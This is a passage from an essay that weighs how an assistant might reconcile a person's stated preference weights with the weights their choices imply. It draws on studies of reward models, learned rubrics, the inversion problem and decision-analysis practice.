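Okabe and colleagues conclude that the experts have a criterion of their own, "one they can apply but cannot write down". The experiment gives much better evidence that they can apply it than that they cannot write it down, because nobody asked them to try. The guidance shown with the larger set of votes put part of the criterion into words. It described a flatter band as one with a wider flat region, ideally isolated from other bands, and the score does not measure isolation. An AI model given the same images, question and guidance as the ten experts matched their majority on 25 of the 27 pairs where the majority and the score differed. A better formula might therefore capture much of what the experts saw, but it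 was their choices that revealed the gap in the existing one.

The researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to the votes and used it to steer an AI system that generates crystal structures. Of the 796 generated structures that the reward model rated in its top tenth, 221 had no band that qualified for scoring under the original score. The reward model also gave a high rating to KCo₂As₂. Using the score would exclude this known compound, although physicists had already attributed its unusual magnetic behaviour to a flat band. Laboratory tests of the new candidates are still to come.

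### Many weightings fit the same choices

The main objection to following choices is that they rarely single out one set of weights. If the renter picks the A-type flat in eight of ten choices between pairs like A and B, those choices fit a renter who puts a weight of 0.67 on rent and follows it loosely (b = 0.1) just as well as one who puts 0.6 on rent and follows it more strictly (b = 0.17). Neither estimate shows how the remaining weight divides between commute and space.

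In the vehicle study, Dias and colleagues show two sets of value functions that both reproduce all 14 of one respondent's choices. One gives no weight to range and emissions, while the other gives weight to all four attributes. Across all respondents, the gap between a person's largest and smallest weights averaged 0.59 with the basic method and 0.33 with the refined one, although both methods used the same choices. An assistant that reported either set of weights as "what you care about" would be claiming too much.

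*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that researchers have known since at least 2000 that more than one reward function can usually explain the same behaviour. More comparisons can help. According to *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a relatively small number is enough in principle if the true reward is a weighted sum of known properties. This would apply to a renter who cares only about rent, commute and space.

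In other cases, more data of the same kind won't help. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people who don't examine their options fully and partly follow defaults. It writes the log-odds of choosing i over j (the logarithm of the probability of choosing i divided by that of choosing j) as

ℓᵢⱼ = βᵢⱼ(vᵢ − vⱼ) + ηᵢⱼ

Here v is what the person would value on reflection, β is how much attention they pay, and η is the effect of the default. If the renter picks A 80 per cent of the time, ℓ is about 1.4. A may be worth more to the renter, or B may be worth more but A was at the top of the page. For any values of v, some values of η fit the data perfectly, so we can't tell which explanation is right by training a larger reward model or collecting more clicks.

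*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) shows that local pairwise comparisons alone can't identify perfectly inseparable priorities, so a learner needs richer questions. This is a difficulty for the claim that choices carry information about how criteria interact, because a person's choices may well reflect such priorities without giving an analyst any way to recover them.

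A supporter of following choices can answer that an assistant needs to find the best flat, not the exact weights. If every weighting that fits the renter's past choices puts the same flat first, the ambiguity does no harm. Decision analysts have methods for checking this across all compatible value functions. If the weightings put different flats first, the assistant can ask for another comparison or, like Bernheim, accept that the evidence is inconclusive.

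This answer works better for a shortlist of flats than for training an AI system. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that comparisons reveal differences in reward only for the kinds of response that people compared. A system in training searches for responses with ever higher scores, and may produce some unlike any that people judged. Reward functions that ranked the responses in every original comparison the same way can rank these new ones differently.

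### Rubrics learned from preferences

Another reply is to turn the choices into explicit criteria that people can inspect. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 5,651 pairs of long research reports. For each pair, at least three experts from a pool of 16 chose the report they preferred overall, and the majority decided. The researchers then trained a language model to write a weighted rubric for each question. A judge model scored both reports on every criterion, and each report's total was the weighted average of its scores. The rubric-writing model gained a point if the experts' preferred report scored higher and lost one if it didn't. Training also rewarded rubrics that another language model rated as coherent and complete.

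The table shows how often each kind of rubric picked the report that experts preferred, in pairs kept out of training. It also shows how an AI system trained with each kind of rubric scored on a benchmark for research reports. Without such training, the system scored 41.8.

| Rubric | Agreement with experts (%) | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|
| General criteria written by people | 48.8 | 42.9 |
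| Written for each question by GPT-5 | 60.8 | 43.4 |
| Written for each question, learned from experts' choices | 65.7 | 49.3 |

The general criteria did no better than chance, but they were at a disadvantage because they were the same for every question. The same rubric-writing model before training is a fairer comparison. It reached 58.5 per cent, so learning from choices added about seven points. Two experts agreed with each other on 71.4 per cent of pairs, which suggests that much of the remaining error comes from pairs on which people differ. The benchmark gain is also encouraging, although language models did the scoring.

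*CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) derives criteria more directly. A large language model examines the chosen and rejected answers, quotes the passages that seem to explain the choice, and condenses the differences into a short rubric. The researchers keep the rubric only if a judge that follows it picks the answer the person chose. They used 3,000 comparisons to train a smaller model to write such rubrics. With these rubrics, an 8-billion-parameter judge without further training averaged 85.8 per cent on three benchmarks of preference judgment, against 81.4 per cent for the best conventional reward model they tested, a much larger model.

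These results answer part of the objection. Choices can yield criteria that help predict them, and a user could read and dispute those criteria before an assistant relied on them. But the results don't show that people used those criteria. Liu and colleagues also randomly deleted a few criteria from an existing set of rubrics, most of which had at least seven, and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy of about 95.7 per cent fell by at most 0.42 percentage points. They take this as evidence that many criteria are redundant. It also means that quite different rubrics can reproduce the same choices almost equally well, just as quite different weights can.

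## The case for treating both as evidence of one underlying preference

Quite different weights can reproduce the same choices, and stated weights may be little more than numbers that sounded reasonable. Some researchers treat both difficulties as ordinary measurement error. On this view, the person has a preference that neither their weights nor their choices exactly match. Each is a noisy reading of it, and an assistant should estimate the preference from the two together. (Some psychologists deny that there is any such preference to find.)

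The usual way to combine two noisy readings is to average them, giving more influence to the more precise one. The renter's stated weight on rent is 0.4, and their choices imply 0.7. Suppose that stated weights typically miss the true weight by 0.1 and inferred weights by 0.2, in either direction. Statisticians weight each reading by one over its squared error, which here gives 100 and 25. The estimate is then (100 × 0.4 + 25 × 0.7) ÷ 125 = 0.46, which is below the tipping point of 0.5, so the assistant should recommend flat B. If the errors are swapped, the estimate is 0.64 and the assistant should recommend A. The recommendation changes from B to A when the weight inferred from choices counts for more than a third of the average.

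This calculation assumes that the errors are random and unrelated. If the renter chose all those earlier flats when money was short, 0.7 may accurately reflect what they wanted then, and averaging won't correct for the change since. An assistant therefore needs some idea of how each estimate could be wrong.

### The inversion problem

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and two co-authors named this difficulty in *The Inversion Problem* (2023). An inversion problem arises when someone wants to know a mental state, such as a preference, but has data only on behaviour. They compare it to sonar. A submarine's crew can time an echo, but to convert that time into a distance they must know how fast sound travels through water of that temperature, pressure and salinity. Likewise, to infer preferences from behaviour, an analyst needs a model of how preferences produce behaviour, including how that process fails.

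Their main example is an imaginary "smart pantry" that restocks itself according to what its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos and used to limit how many they ate by buying only small bags. The pantry detects that the Doritos always run out, so it orders larger bags, then more of them. It predicts the owner's eating very well, but the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to. Another ten years of data would improve the prediction, but the pantry would still order too many Doritos.

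Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe an audit of Facebook's Feed, which ranks friends' posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. Even after the auditors allowed for the user's interest in the content, Feed ranked posts lower if they came from friends of another race in the United States or another religion in India. Yet when the auditors asked users how much they wanted to see particular posts, users valued these posts about as much as those from friends of their own race or religion.

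The bias did not appear in Facebook's suggestions of new friends, which people consider more carefully than posts they are scrolling past. In a laboratory version of the task, time pressure seemed to increase it. Together these results support the explanation that people favour others like themselves when they click quickly but not when they choose more slowly, which gives designers a reason to distrust quick clicks. The survey questions were about whole posts rather than weights, so the answers are evidence for adding a second signal, but not for using stated weights in particular.

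Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest two ways to find such errors. One is to compare behaviours that take different amounts of thought, such as clicking on an article and reading it to the end. Where these differ, the clicks probably need correcting. The other is to ask a small sample of people what they want on reflection, then apply the pattern to everyone else. If a survey found that 50-year-olds with pantries regretted their Doritos and 18-year-old athletes didn't, the manufacturer could treat the same purchase differently for each group.

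Search engines are a modest precedent. People tend to click on results near the top of the page even when better ones are lower down. Researchers measured this effect with eye tracking, and engineers used the measurements to improve the rankings.

Nobody has a general method for doing this, as Kleinberg and Mullainathan admit. Psychologists can often say which way a bias pushes people but not how far. For instance, data on fast and slow clicks may show that bias falls as people slow down, but not how much would remain if they thought harder than anyone in the data did. The analyst can then give only a range for what the person wants.

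### Naming the reasons for a choice

A single choice has many possible explanations. Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student wanted small classes, not a university that comes early in the alphabet. A standard preference model has no reason to favour the first explanation if both features are in its data. The method in *From Weights to Words* uses a language model to supply this kind of background knowledge. For films, it works as follows:

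1. The researchers sample 100 pairs of films, from very similar to very different.
2. A language model writes five reasons for preferring each film in a pair, worded so that they could apply to other films.
3. The language model groups the reasons into about 50 themes and condenses these into ten dimensions, each with a name and a description of its two ends. "Emotional depth", for example, has *Meet the Spartans* near one end and *The Color Purple* near the other.
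4. The language model compares films two at a time on each dimension, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the verdicts into scores.
5. A second model represents each film's description as 4,096 numbers. A regression finds the combination of those numbers that best predicts the scores on each dimension.

Any film with a written description can then receive ten scores, and the researchers need to estimate only ten weights per person instead of 4,096. They used the same procedure for everyday moral dilemmas, where the dimensions included moral integrity, privacy and financial prudence.

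People have no say in the list of dimensions used to describe their preferences. Someone who picks films by running time can't express that through any of the ten dimensions. The method also seems less complete for AI responses, which matter most for training assistants. Fifteen dimensions, including conciseness and clarity, captured only 6 per cent of the variation between responses in the second model's representation, compared with 15 per cent for the ten film dimensions.

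### Editing the inferences

After each choice, the software shows the three dimensions on which the two options differ most, each with a statement of what the choice seems to imply, such as "You aren't into action intensity". In one version, people can only keep or remove each statement. In the other, they can change it to any of five levels: prefer to skip, aren't into, are indifferent to, like, or love.

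Each level stands for a number, which is negative for the first two, zero for indifference and positive for the last two. Removing a statement also counts as zero. For each dimension, the researchers average these numbers over all the times it appeared. The ten averages form the edited profile, written θ̄. The final weights are the θ that makes this total as small as possible:

−Σₜ log σ(sₜ uₜ·θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

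The first part measures how badly the weights fit the choices. It is the same penalty that developers use to train reward models. For choice t, uₜ lists the differences between the two options on the ten dimensions, and uₜ·θ is their weighted sum, which is how far the first option leads. The sign sₜ is +1 if the person chose the first option and −1 if they chose the second. The function σ converts a lead into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

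The second part is the sum of the squared weights. It penalises large weights, which keeps the model from inferring strong tastes from a handful of choices. The number λ sets the strength of this penalty.

The third part adds up the squared gaps between the weights and the edited profile. The researchers call its strength, μ, a "trust ratio" between feedback and choices. The edits have no effect if μ is zero, but if it is very large, the weights nearly equal the edited profile, whatever the person chose.

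Before this step, the researchers rescale the edited profile to the same overall size as the weights fitted to choices alone. The edits can therefore change how much each dimension counts relative to the others, but they add no information about how strong the person's tastes are overall. Each new choice adds a term to the first part while μ stays the same, so the edits matter less as choices accumulate. In the experiments, edits likewise helped most after the first few choices, and their advantage then shrank.

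Each statement is derived from the choice the person has just made, so the edits are not an independent second measure of preference. If someone keeps every statement, the formula mostly counts the same choices twice. Setting a level is closer to stating a weight, though the preselected level may influence the answer.

### Profiles that people like but that predict no better

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method online with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. Each person compared 20 pairs, choosing either the action that was "more ethical or understandable" or the film they would rather watch right now. The researchers randomly assigned people to make no edits, to keep or remove statements, or to set levels. They measured accuracy by fitting the model to all but one of a person's choices, predicting the one left out, and repeating this for each choice. They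 used other participants' data to set μ.

For people who made no edits, the researchers compared the ten named dimensions with ten random combinations of the same underlying numbers. For people who made edits, they compared the model with and without those edits. This second group also read a written profile from each version and rated which they preferred on a six-point scale, with positive numbers favouring the edited profile.

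| | Dilemmas: change in accuracy (points) | Films: change in accuracy (points) | Dilemmas: preference for edited profile | Films: preference for edited profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named instead of random dimensions | +8.1 | +6.8 | – | – |
| Adding edits: keep or remove | +4.5 | −0.7 | +0.47 | +1.07 |
| Adding edits: set any level | +2.3 | +2.6 | +0.64 | +1.37 |

Naming the dimensions helped more than editing did. Edits improved accuracy in three of the four cases, and the 0.7-point drop in the fourth is too small to distinguish from no change. But people preferred the edited profile in all four cases. They also rated the edited model's predictions as more accurate, although each person rated only one prediction from each model.

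The table understates the gap between how much people liked their profiles and how well those profiles predicted their choices. People judged profiles that the software produced on the spot, with μ fixed in advance at 2 for dilemmas and 1 for films. The accuracy figures use settings that the researchers tuned afterwards, and for dilemmas these nearly always had a μ of 1 or less. With the original settings, edits raised accuracy by only 1.8 and 1.1 points on dilemmas and 0.1 and 0.5 points on films, and only the 1.8-point gain was statistically significant. People therefore endorsed edited profiles that predicted their choices little or no better than the unedited ones.

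One explanation is that the profiles captured something that the choices missed. A person who loves demanding dramas may still want a comedy after a long day, and the film question asked about "right now". Another is that people liked seeing their own edits reflected. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because nobody checked which films people were glad to have watched. Developers therefore can't test whether recommendations have improved by showing users a profile and counting how many approve of it.

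Wojtowicz and colleagues also simulated people and set their true weights. Edits raised accuracy in all four cases, by 1.2 to 5.7 points. But the simulated people reported their weights honestly, apart from a 10 per cent chance of error on each statement. The simulation is therefore evidence that the formula works when statements are noisy reports of the weights behind the choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest that one reason the human results were weaker is that real people may exaggerate or play down particular tastes.

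### Rating attributes and choosing overall

An earlier study, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), collected both kinds of judgment on the same AI responses. Annotators rated two responses to each prompt on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then said which was better overall, by how much, and why. The researchers kept 7,118 pairs on which annotators agreed reasonably well.

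The two kinds of judgment overlapped a great deal, with a correlation of 0.90 between the overall preference and the difference in the two responses' helpfulness ratings. But in 45.5 per cent of cases where the ratings were tied, annotators still consistently preferred one response, so the comparison recorded distinctions that a five-point scale missed.

The researchers then trained reward models on each kind of data and tested them on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. A model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 per cent, and the best model trained only on comparisons scored 92.7. Training on the ratings first and the comparisons second gave 93.7, or 94.1 after a further adjustment. This supports the idea that each kind of data contains information the other lacks, though the gain was only about one percentage point.

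The results from Wang and colleagues are weaker evidence about stated weights, because nobody asked the annotators how much each attribute should count. Their ratings supply only the scores in an additive value model. To combine all five ratings, Wang and colleagues searched a grid of more than four million combinations of weights, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, for the one that did best on RewardBench. Even with weights tuned on the benchmark itself, the five-attribute model scored 92.4 on it, below the model that used only helpfulness. The best comparison was therefore between two kinds of overall judgment, a general rating and a choice.

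The guidelines also set priorities for the annotators' choices, telling them to put following instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and to prefer the shorter response if everything else was equal. Because annotators also made both judgments in one sitting, some of the agreement between them may come from the procedure.

Reward models that read both responses and named a winner scored lower when trained to write out the annotators' reasons (88.1 per cent) than when trained only on the verdict (90.0 per cent). The researchers warn that a larger dataset or more structured explanations might change this result.

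Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) expanded the successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, to 40,476 samples and recruited specialists for science, programming and 13 languages other than English. They asked annotators for an overall preference and a reason of one or two sentences but no longer collected ratings of separate attributes, so the dataset can't be used to repeat the matched comparison.

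### Instructions as evidence in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI takes a related position in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, the company argues that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI wants models to serve what people value and to treat instructions as usually the clearest signal of what that is. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend and prefer.

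On this approach, an instruction is strong evidence of what someone wants, but not the only evidence. If a shopper asks for a quiet vacuum cleaner but keeps marking noisy ones "More like this", an assistant would presumably start from the request and treat the clicks as context. The word "ordinarily" allows exceptions, but OpenAI gives no equivalent of μ to determine how many clicks outweigh a stated request.

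Worked examples could fill that gap. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says his main new complaint about the updated spec is that several considerations all support the same answer in many of the added examples, so the examples don't show what a model should do in hard cases. A conflict between what a user says and does is one of those hard cases.

### What counts as getting the balance right

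The main objection to combining the two signals is that setting μ requires a standard for judging which values are better, and the obvious standards already favour one of the signals.

Wojtowicz and colleagues set μ by how well the model predicts choices it hasn't seen. Suppose the pantry's owner edits their profile to say that they want fewer Doritos but goes on eating as many as before. The edit makes predictions worse, and a developer who tunes the system on purchases will reduce μ until the edit has almost no effect. Under this standard, stated weights can fill gaps in the record of choices, but choices override them whenever the two persistently disagree. Asking people which profile they prefer favors stated weights, because they compare the profiles with what they have just said about themselves.

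The choice of benchmark can change the verdict on a reward model. The model that combined ratings with comparisons scored 94.1 per cent on RewardBench but only 70.7 on RM-Bench, a newer test that Wang and colleagues used for the successor dataset. For its chat questions, RM-Bench's creators took good responses from a strong model and inserted errors, sometimes by changing a single word. In the hardest pairs, where the wrong response is longer or more elaborately formatted than the right one, the model was right only 48.0 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

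RM-Bench avoids relying on anyone's taste because its wrong responses contain errors that people can check. The renter's choice can't be checked this way, since neither flat is an error. Kleinberg and Mullainathan would use people's considered answers, collected from a small sample, as the standard. They define a preference as what someone would choose if they chose more deliberately, and they concede that nobody can measure true preferences. Their definition favours slow judgments over fast ones, but it doesn't necessarily favour weights over choices, because a decision made after visiting both flats may be at least as deliberate as numbers typed into a form.

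That suggests testing against choices people make under good conditions, or against what they do after living with the result, such as whether the renter renews the lease. No such standard is neutral, but a developer can choose one that fits the product's purpose. A film service that only wants to predict tonight's choice has good reason to tune on past choices. The pantry's manufacturer needs satisfied customers to buy another pantry, so it would do better to find out whether owners are glad they bought the first.

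The recommendation to the renter switches from flat B to flat A once the renter's choices count for more than a third of the average. If the assistant has no good evidence about whether the choices should count for more or less than a third, its estimate is a poor reason to pick either flat without asking the renter.

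## The case for letting the person resolve the conflict first

Many psychologists doubt that a renter always has a preference before an assistant asks which flat they want. In the 1990s, Paul Slovic argued that people often build a preference while they are deciding, as did John Payne and James Bettman with several collaborators. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) summarise this research in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* by saying that preferences are more like the product of architecture than of archaeology.

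The renter may never have settled how much rent matters. If so, the renter's two weights on rent, 0.4 and 0.7, are not estimates of the same number, and neither is wrong. Averaging them would not estimate anything, so the assistant would do better to help the renter form a preference carefully.

A milder version of this view is that people have rough preferences and construct only the details. The renter may know that rent matters a lot without knowing whether it matters more than commute and space combined. This is enough to justify asking the renter, because the choice between flats A and B depends on that detail.

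### Weights that move towards the choice

Simon and colleagues tested whether people's weights change as they make a decision. They asked 28 students in Los Angeles to imagine looking for their first job after university. The students rated how desirable various job features were and weighted salary, holiday, commute and type of office from 0 to 8. They then chose between two jobs. One paid $40,800 a year and offered more holiday, but had a cubicle and a 35-minute commute. The other paid $39,400 and offered little holiday, but had a private office and an 18-minute commute. The students repeated their ratings straight after choosing and again a week later, when the researchers told them that both companies had moved out of state.

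| Average weight (0 to 8) | Before the choice | Just after | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes on which the chosen job was better | 5.7 | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Attributes on which the chosen job was worse | 5.7 | 4.6 | 4.8 |

Before the choice, the students gave the same average weight to the attributes on which their eventual pick was better and those on which it was worse. Just afterwards, the averages differed by 1.3 points, almost entirely because the students now cared less about the attributes on which their chosen job was worse. Earlier experiments had found that such *coherence shifts* mostly happen before people reach a decision, so they are not just later excuses.

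Simon and colleagues conclude that the shifts are temporary. Their evidence is good for the desirability ratings, which were back near their starting level after a week. In a second experiment, 82 students chose between two pairs of jobs, and the ratings returned to their starting level within 15 minutes in three of the four groups of choosers. The evidence is weaker for the weights, because the attributes on which the chosen job was worse had regained very little weight after a week. The gap between these and the other attributes had mostly closed, but mainly because the others had lost weight too.

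The experiments also count against the stronger view that people have no preference until they decide. The students' choices generally matched their initial ratings, and the shifts strengthened those preferences.

The timing of a question about weights therefore matters. If the renter is already leaning towards flat A when stating weights, the weights will partly reflect that leaning, so their agreement with the choice is weak evidence that either is right.

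### How decision analysts reconcile

Decision analysts ask for the same preference in more than one way and look for contradictions. Aubert, Schmid and Lienert (2024), in *Can online interfaces enhance learning for public decision-making?*, describe the usual checks. An analyst can ask for swing weights, then for trade-offs between pairs of attributes, and compare the weights from the two methods. The analyst can also calculate weights without using the client's answer about one pair of attributes, then check whether those weights predict that answer. If the answers conflict, the analyst goes through the questions with the client again.

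The analyst can also compare the ranking that the weights imply with the client's own. If the two differ, the additive model helps locate the conflict. For any two options, the analyst multiplies the difference in their scores on each attribute by that attribute's weight. The largest results show which judgments matter most, and the client can then revise the weights, the scores, the list of attributes or the choice itself.

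Sometimes one set of weights isn't enough. In *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, Phillips describes experts comparing agents that make magnetic resonance scans clearer. The experts couldn't agree on weights because these depended on the patient. Phillips suggested that they imagine a typical patient. This produced weights, but the experts doubted that the model would apply to their own patients. They eventually described eight types of patient and agreed on separate weights for each.

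In another of Phillips's cases, an overall judgment changed. A British government committee had to recommend what to do with the country's radioactive waste. Experts scored nine options, six for storing the waste and three for disposing of it deep underground, on 26 criteria. To set swing weights, members of the public and interested organisations compared the possible improvements two at a time, gave 100 points to the one that mattered most and rated the others against it.

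Deep disposal came out ahead with every group's weights, and it stayed ahead when the committee used the experts' pessimistic scores for it. One member, a former chair of Greenpeace UK, had said he would never accept deep disposal because all rock has cracks. He told Phillips he changed his mind because all the other options were worse.

Phillips calls a model *requisite* when it is just good enough to resolve the problem. Two signs of this are that working on the model no longer gives anyone new intuitions and that the person responsible no longer feels uneasy about what to do. The analyst can then stop, even if some of the numbers are still rough.

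Clients may also need to learn how to answer the questions. Anderson and Clemen (2013), in *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments*, propose a procedure with three steps:

1. In *training*, the client works through judgment tasks unrelated to the decision, using values that the analyst supplies. The client can therefore learn the method without having to work out their own preferences at the same time.
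2. In *practice*, the client uses the same tasks on a familiar decision.
3. In *application*, the client turns to the decision that needs making.

Anderson and Clemen tried this with two managers of oyster habitats. They wanted to reduce the *prominence effect*, people's tendency to give the most important attribute more weight when choosing than when matching. The managers' final weights appeared to be free of it. This is encouraging, but two people are too few to establish whether the procedure works reliably or which of its steps matter.

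### A session with the renter

Suppose the available flats cost £1,000 to £1,400 a month, are 10 to 60 minutes from work and have 30 to 80 square metres, and that scores change evenly across each range. Flat A then costs £1,040, is 40 minutes from work and has 50 square metres. Flat B costs £1,200, is 20 minutes from work and has 70 square metres.

The assistant first shows the renter that the stated weights put B ahead by 8 points, while the weights inferred from past choices put A ahead by 16. It then asks a matching question: at what rent would flat B be exactly as attractive as flat A? The stated weights imply an answer of £1,280, and the inferred weights imply about £1,110. The renter thinks about what else the money could buy and says £1,230. If commute and space still count equally, this answer implies a weight of about 0.46 on rent and puts B ahead by about 3 points.

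Next, the assistant shows the renter the past choices that don't fit this answer. The renter sees that nearly all of them date from a year on a trainee's salary and decides to disregard them. If the choices had been more recent, the renter might have decided that £1,230 was wishful thinking.

Finally, the assistant asks the renter to check the scores. The renter remembers that trains from flat B's station often run late, and thinks the journey takes about 30 minutes. B's commute score falls from 80 to 60, and A now leads by 2 points.

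With these weights, B ranks first only if the journey takes less than about 26 minutes. The renter can check that by taking the train one morning, so the weights need no further revision. Averaging 0.4 and 0.7 would not have revealed the old salary or the late trains.

### Which side people revise

The closest direct tests of what people do when they see a conflict between their stated weights and their choices come from research on gambling. In those studies, people's choices conflicted with general rules of consistency rather than with stated weights.

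This research goes back to a 1952 conference in Paris, where the economist Maurice Allais presented some gambles to the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage's choices broke a principle of his own theory, the *sure-thing principle*. Under this principle, a result that two gambles share in some circumstances should not affect which one a person prefers. On reflection, Savage changed his choice and said he had corrected an error. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, argue that Savage's reasoning doesn't support the view that behavioural scientists can identify and counteract errors in other people's choices. If they are right, this is a reason to let the renter decide whether choosing flat A was a mistake.

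In 1974, Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people imaginary gambles of this kind, showed each person an argument for the opposite pattern of choices, and let them choose again. Breaking the principle remained the most common pattern. About half a century later, economists repeated the test with 147 people and real money, and 60 people broke the principle at first. After reading an argument for the principle, 32 of them changed their choices to follow it. But 33 of the 87 who had initially followed it switched to breaking it after reading an argument for doing so. The number of people breaking the principle therefore only changed from 60 to 61.

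In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked 110 people, mostly students, whether they wanted each of six rules to make a choice for them. One rule, transitivity, says that someone who chooses A over B and B over C should also choose A over C. On average, about 85 per cent of people accepted a rule and only about 10 per cent accepted its opposite, so they were not just agreeing to everything.

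The same people then chose between lotteries that the researchers had picked because people often break the rules when choosing between them. Whenever someone broke a rule they had accepted, the researchers showed them the rule and their choices side by side. The person could then change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither, and any of these decisions could affect their payment.

People changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 per cent of conflicts, dropped the rule in 13 per cent, and left the conflict as it was in 37 per cent. The gap was smaller for the independence axiom, which is closely related to the sure-thing principle, with 34 per cent changing their choices and 16 per cent dropping the rule.

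The result may differ from the 1974 one because Nielsen and Rehbeck confronted people with rules they had already accepted, while Slovic and Tversky used arguments from the experimenters. The experiments differ in other ways too, so this is only a guess.

It is also unclear how far these results apply to weights. Transitivity appeals to people as a principle, but few would be as committed to a weight of 0.4. The renter might therefore give up a stated weight more easily than Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants gave up a rule. The 37 per cent of conflicts that people left alone may be more relevant. An assistant can't assume that people will resolve a contradiction once they see it, so it also needs to ask which answer to act on if they don't.

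### Reconciliation without an analyst

Phillips's clients worked with an experienced analyst, but an assistant's users would work with software. Aubert, Esculier and Lienert (2020), in *Recommendations for online elicitation of swing weights from citizens in environmental decision-making*, tested how well people manage without an analyst. They asked 298 people in the Paris region to give swing weights online for decisions about future wastewater systems. Only 12 per cent followed the procedure. Their weights differed from everyone else's, so misunderstood instructions may well have distorted the results. Most people said they were unsure of their answers, and more people said that the survey had strengthened their opinions than that it had changed them.

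In the 2024 study, Aubert and her colleagues tested simpler software on 769 people in Switzerland. Everyone ranked six wastewater systems and gave swing weights to ten objectives. About half also answered trade-off questions, and the software then showed them both sets of weights. It also compared the ranking implied by their weights with the ranking they gave at the start, and invited them to reconsider. This is close to what an assistant would do for the renter.

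The checks had mixed results. People who went through them learned slightly more about wastewater but found the survey more mentally demanding. They were also slightly less confident in the preferences they had expressed, at 3.1 on a five-point scale compared with 3.3, a difference that could be due to chance. In the ordinary version of the survey, 51 per cent of those who started it with the checks finished it, compared with 65 per cent of those who started it without them. (The researchers also tested a version designed as a game, but a server failure affected how many people finished that one.)

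Some people who went through the consistency checks may have stopped trying. Of these 372 people, 40 gave all ten objectives nearly equal weight or put nearly all the weight on one, compared with only two of the other 397. The researchers' statistical analysis didn't establish that the checks caused this, but equal weights are an easy way to finish a tiring survey. Aubert and colleagues still recommend consistency checks but suggest simplifying them by asking people to pick correct statements about their preferences instead of giving more numbers.

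*CritLens* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer program that focuses on finding attributes missing from the list. The program helps people choose products or hotels using customer reviews. A language model proposes criteria and compares their importance in pairs, as in the analytic hierarchy process. The program then groups passages from the reviews by topic and highlights those that no criterion covers.

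A procurement manager who had advised on the design of CritLens used it to choose printers for remote workers. The first list had 15 detailed criteria, which covered 59 per cent of the review passages. Many of the other passages were about clogged printheads, so the manager added a criterion for printhead reliability. The second-ranked printer then moved to first. After 13 rounds of changes, the criteria covered 68 per cent of the passages and the top three printers had stopped changing. In a second trial, an expert choosing a hotel deleted four proposed criteria, including meeting facilities, because no review mentioned them.

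Users can also change the weights by dragging bars. If the pairwise comparisons contradict each other, CritLens can show where the contradiction is, or automatically find a nearby set of comparisons that is acceptably consistent. Only 57 per cent of the 117 sets of comparisons that the language model produced were consistent enough at first, and the automatic repair fixed the rest. Because the software can make weights consistent without anyone thinking about them, consistent weights aren't evidence that a user has resolved anything.

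Eight students who tried CritLens liked adjusting the weights, but those who knew little about the analytic hierarchy process found the display of contradictions abstract. The software also doesn't collect users' overall choices, so it can't show them when those choices conflict with their weights. A developer could add this check by having users rank a few options first, as in the Swiss survey.

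The scores may need revising as well. CritLens scores a printer on a criterion by averaging the overall star ratings of the reviews that mention it. If a customer praises the scanner but gives one star because the printhead broke, that review lowers the scanner's score.

### Cost, influence and conviction

Reconciliation takes time. The median completion time was 42 minutes for the ordinary Swiss survey, which didn't have the checks, and 65 minutes for the game version, which did. One student who tried CritLens said that chatting with a language model was more efficient for small purchases.

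Supporters can reply that most decisions need much less. The renter's session took three short steps, and an assistant could reserve them for decisions that are expensive or hard to reverse. This reply is less convincing for training reward models, because developers can't discuss every comparison with the person who made it. But they could discuss a sample and use the results to correct the rest, as Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest doing with considered answers.

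Whoever runs the session can also influence the outcome. Phillips warns that everything an analyst does, including saying nothing, is an intervention. His own suggestion of a typical patient sent the imaging experts in an unhelpful direction. In the experiment with 147 people, one short argument changed the choices of more than a third of those who read it, whichever side it supported. An AI assistant can easily produce such arguments, and its developer may earn money from one of the options.

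Asking people to reconcile their weights with their choices influences them, but so does asking for weights or showing them options, and reconciliation at least lets them see the conflict. An AI system could limit its influence by following Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, which used neutral wording, made no option the default and let people leave the conflict unresolved.

Even neutral wording may affect people differently. In a shorter online experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that people who scored lower on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to change their answers to fit the rule. They may have made more genuine mistakes, or been quicker to defer to a rule on the screen.

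Finally, someone may agree to a result without being convinced by it. They may just want to finish, or their weights may have shifted temporarily to fit the option they were leaning towards. Their approval at the end of a session doesn't rule this out, since Wojtowicz and colleagues found that people preferred edited profiles even though these predicted their choices little or no better than the unedited ones.

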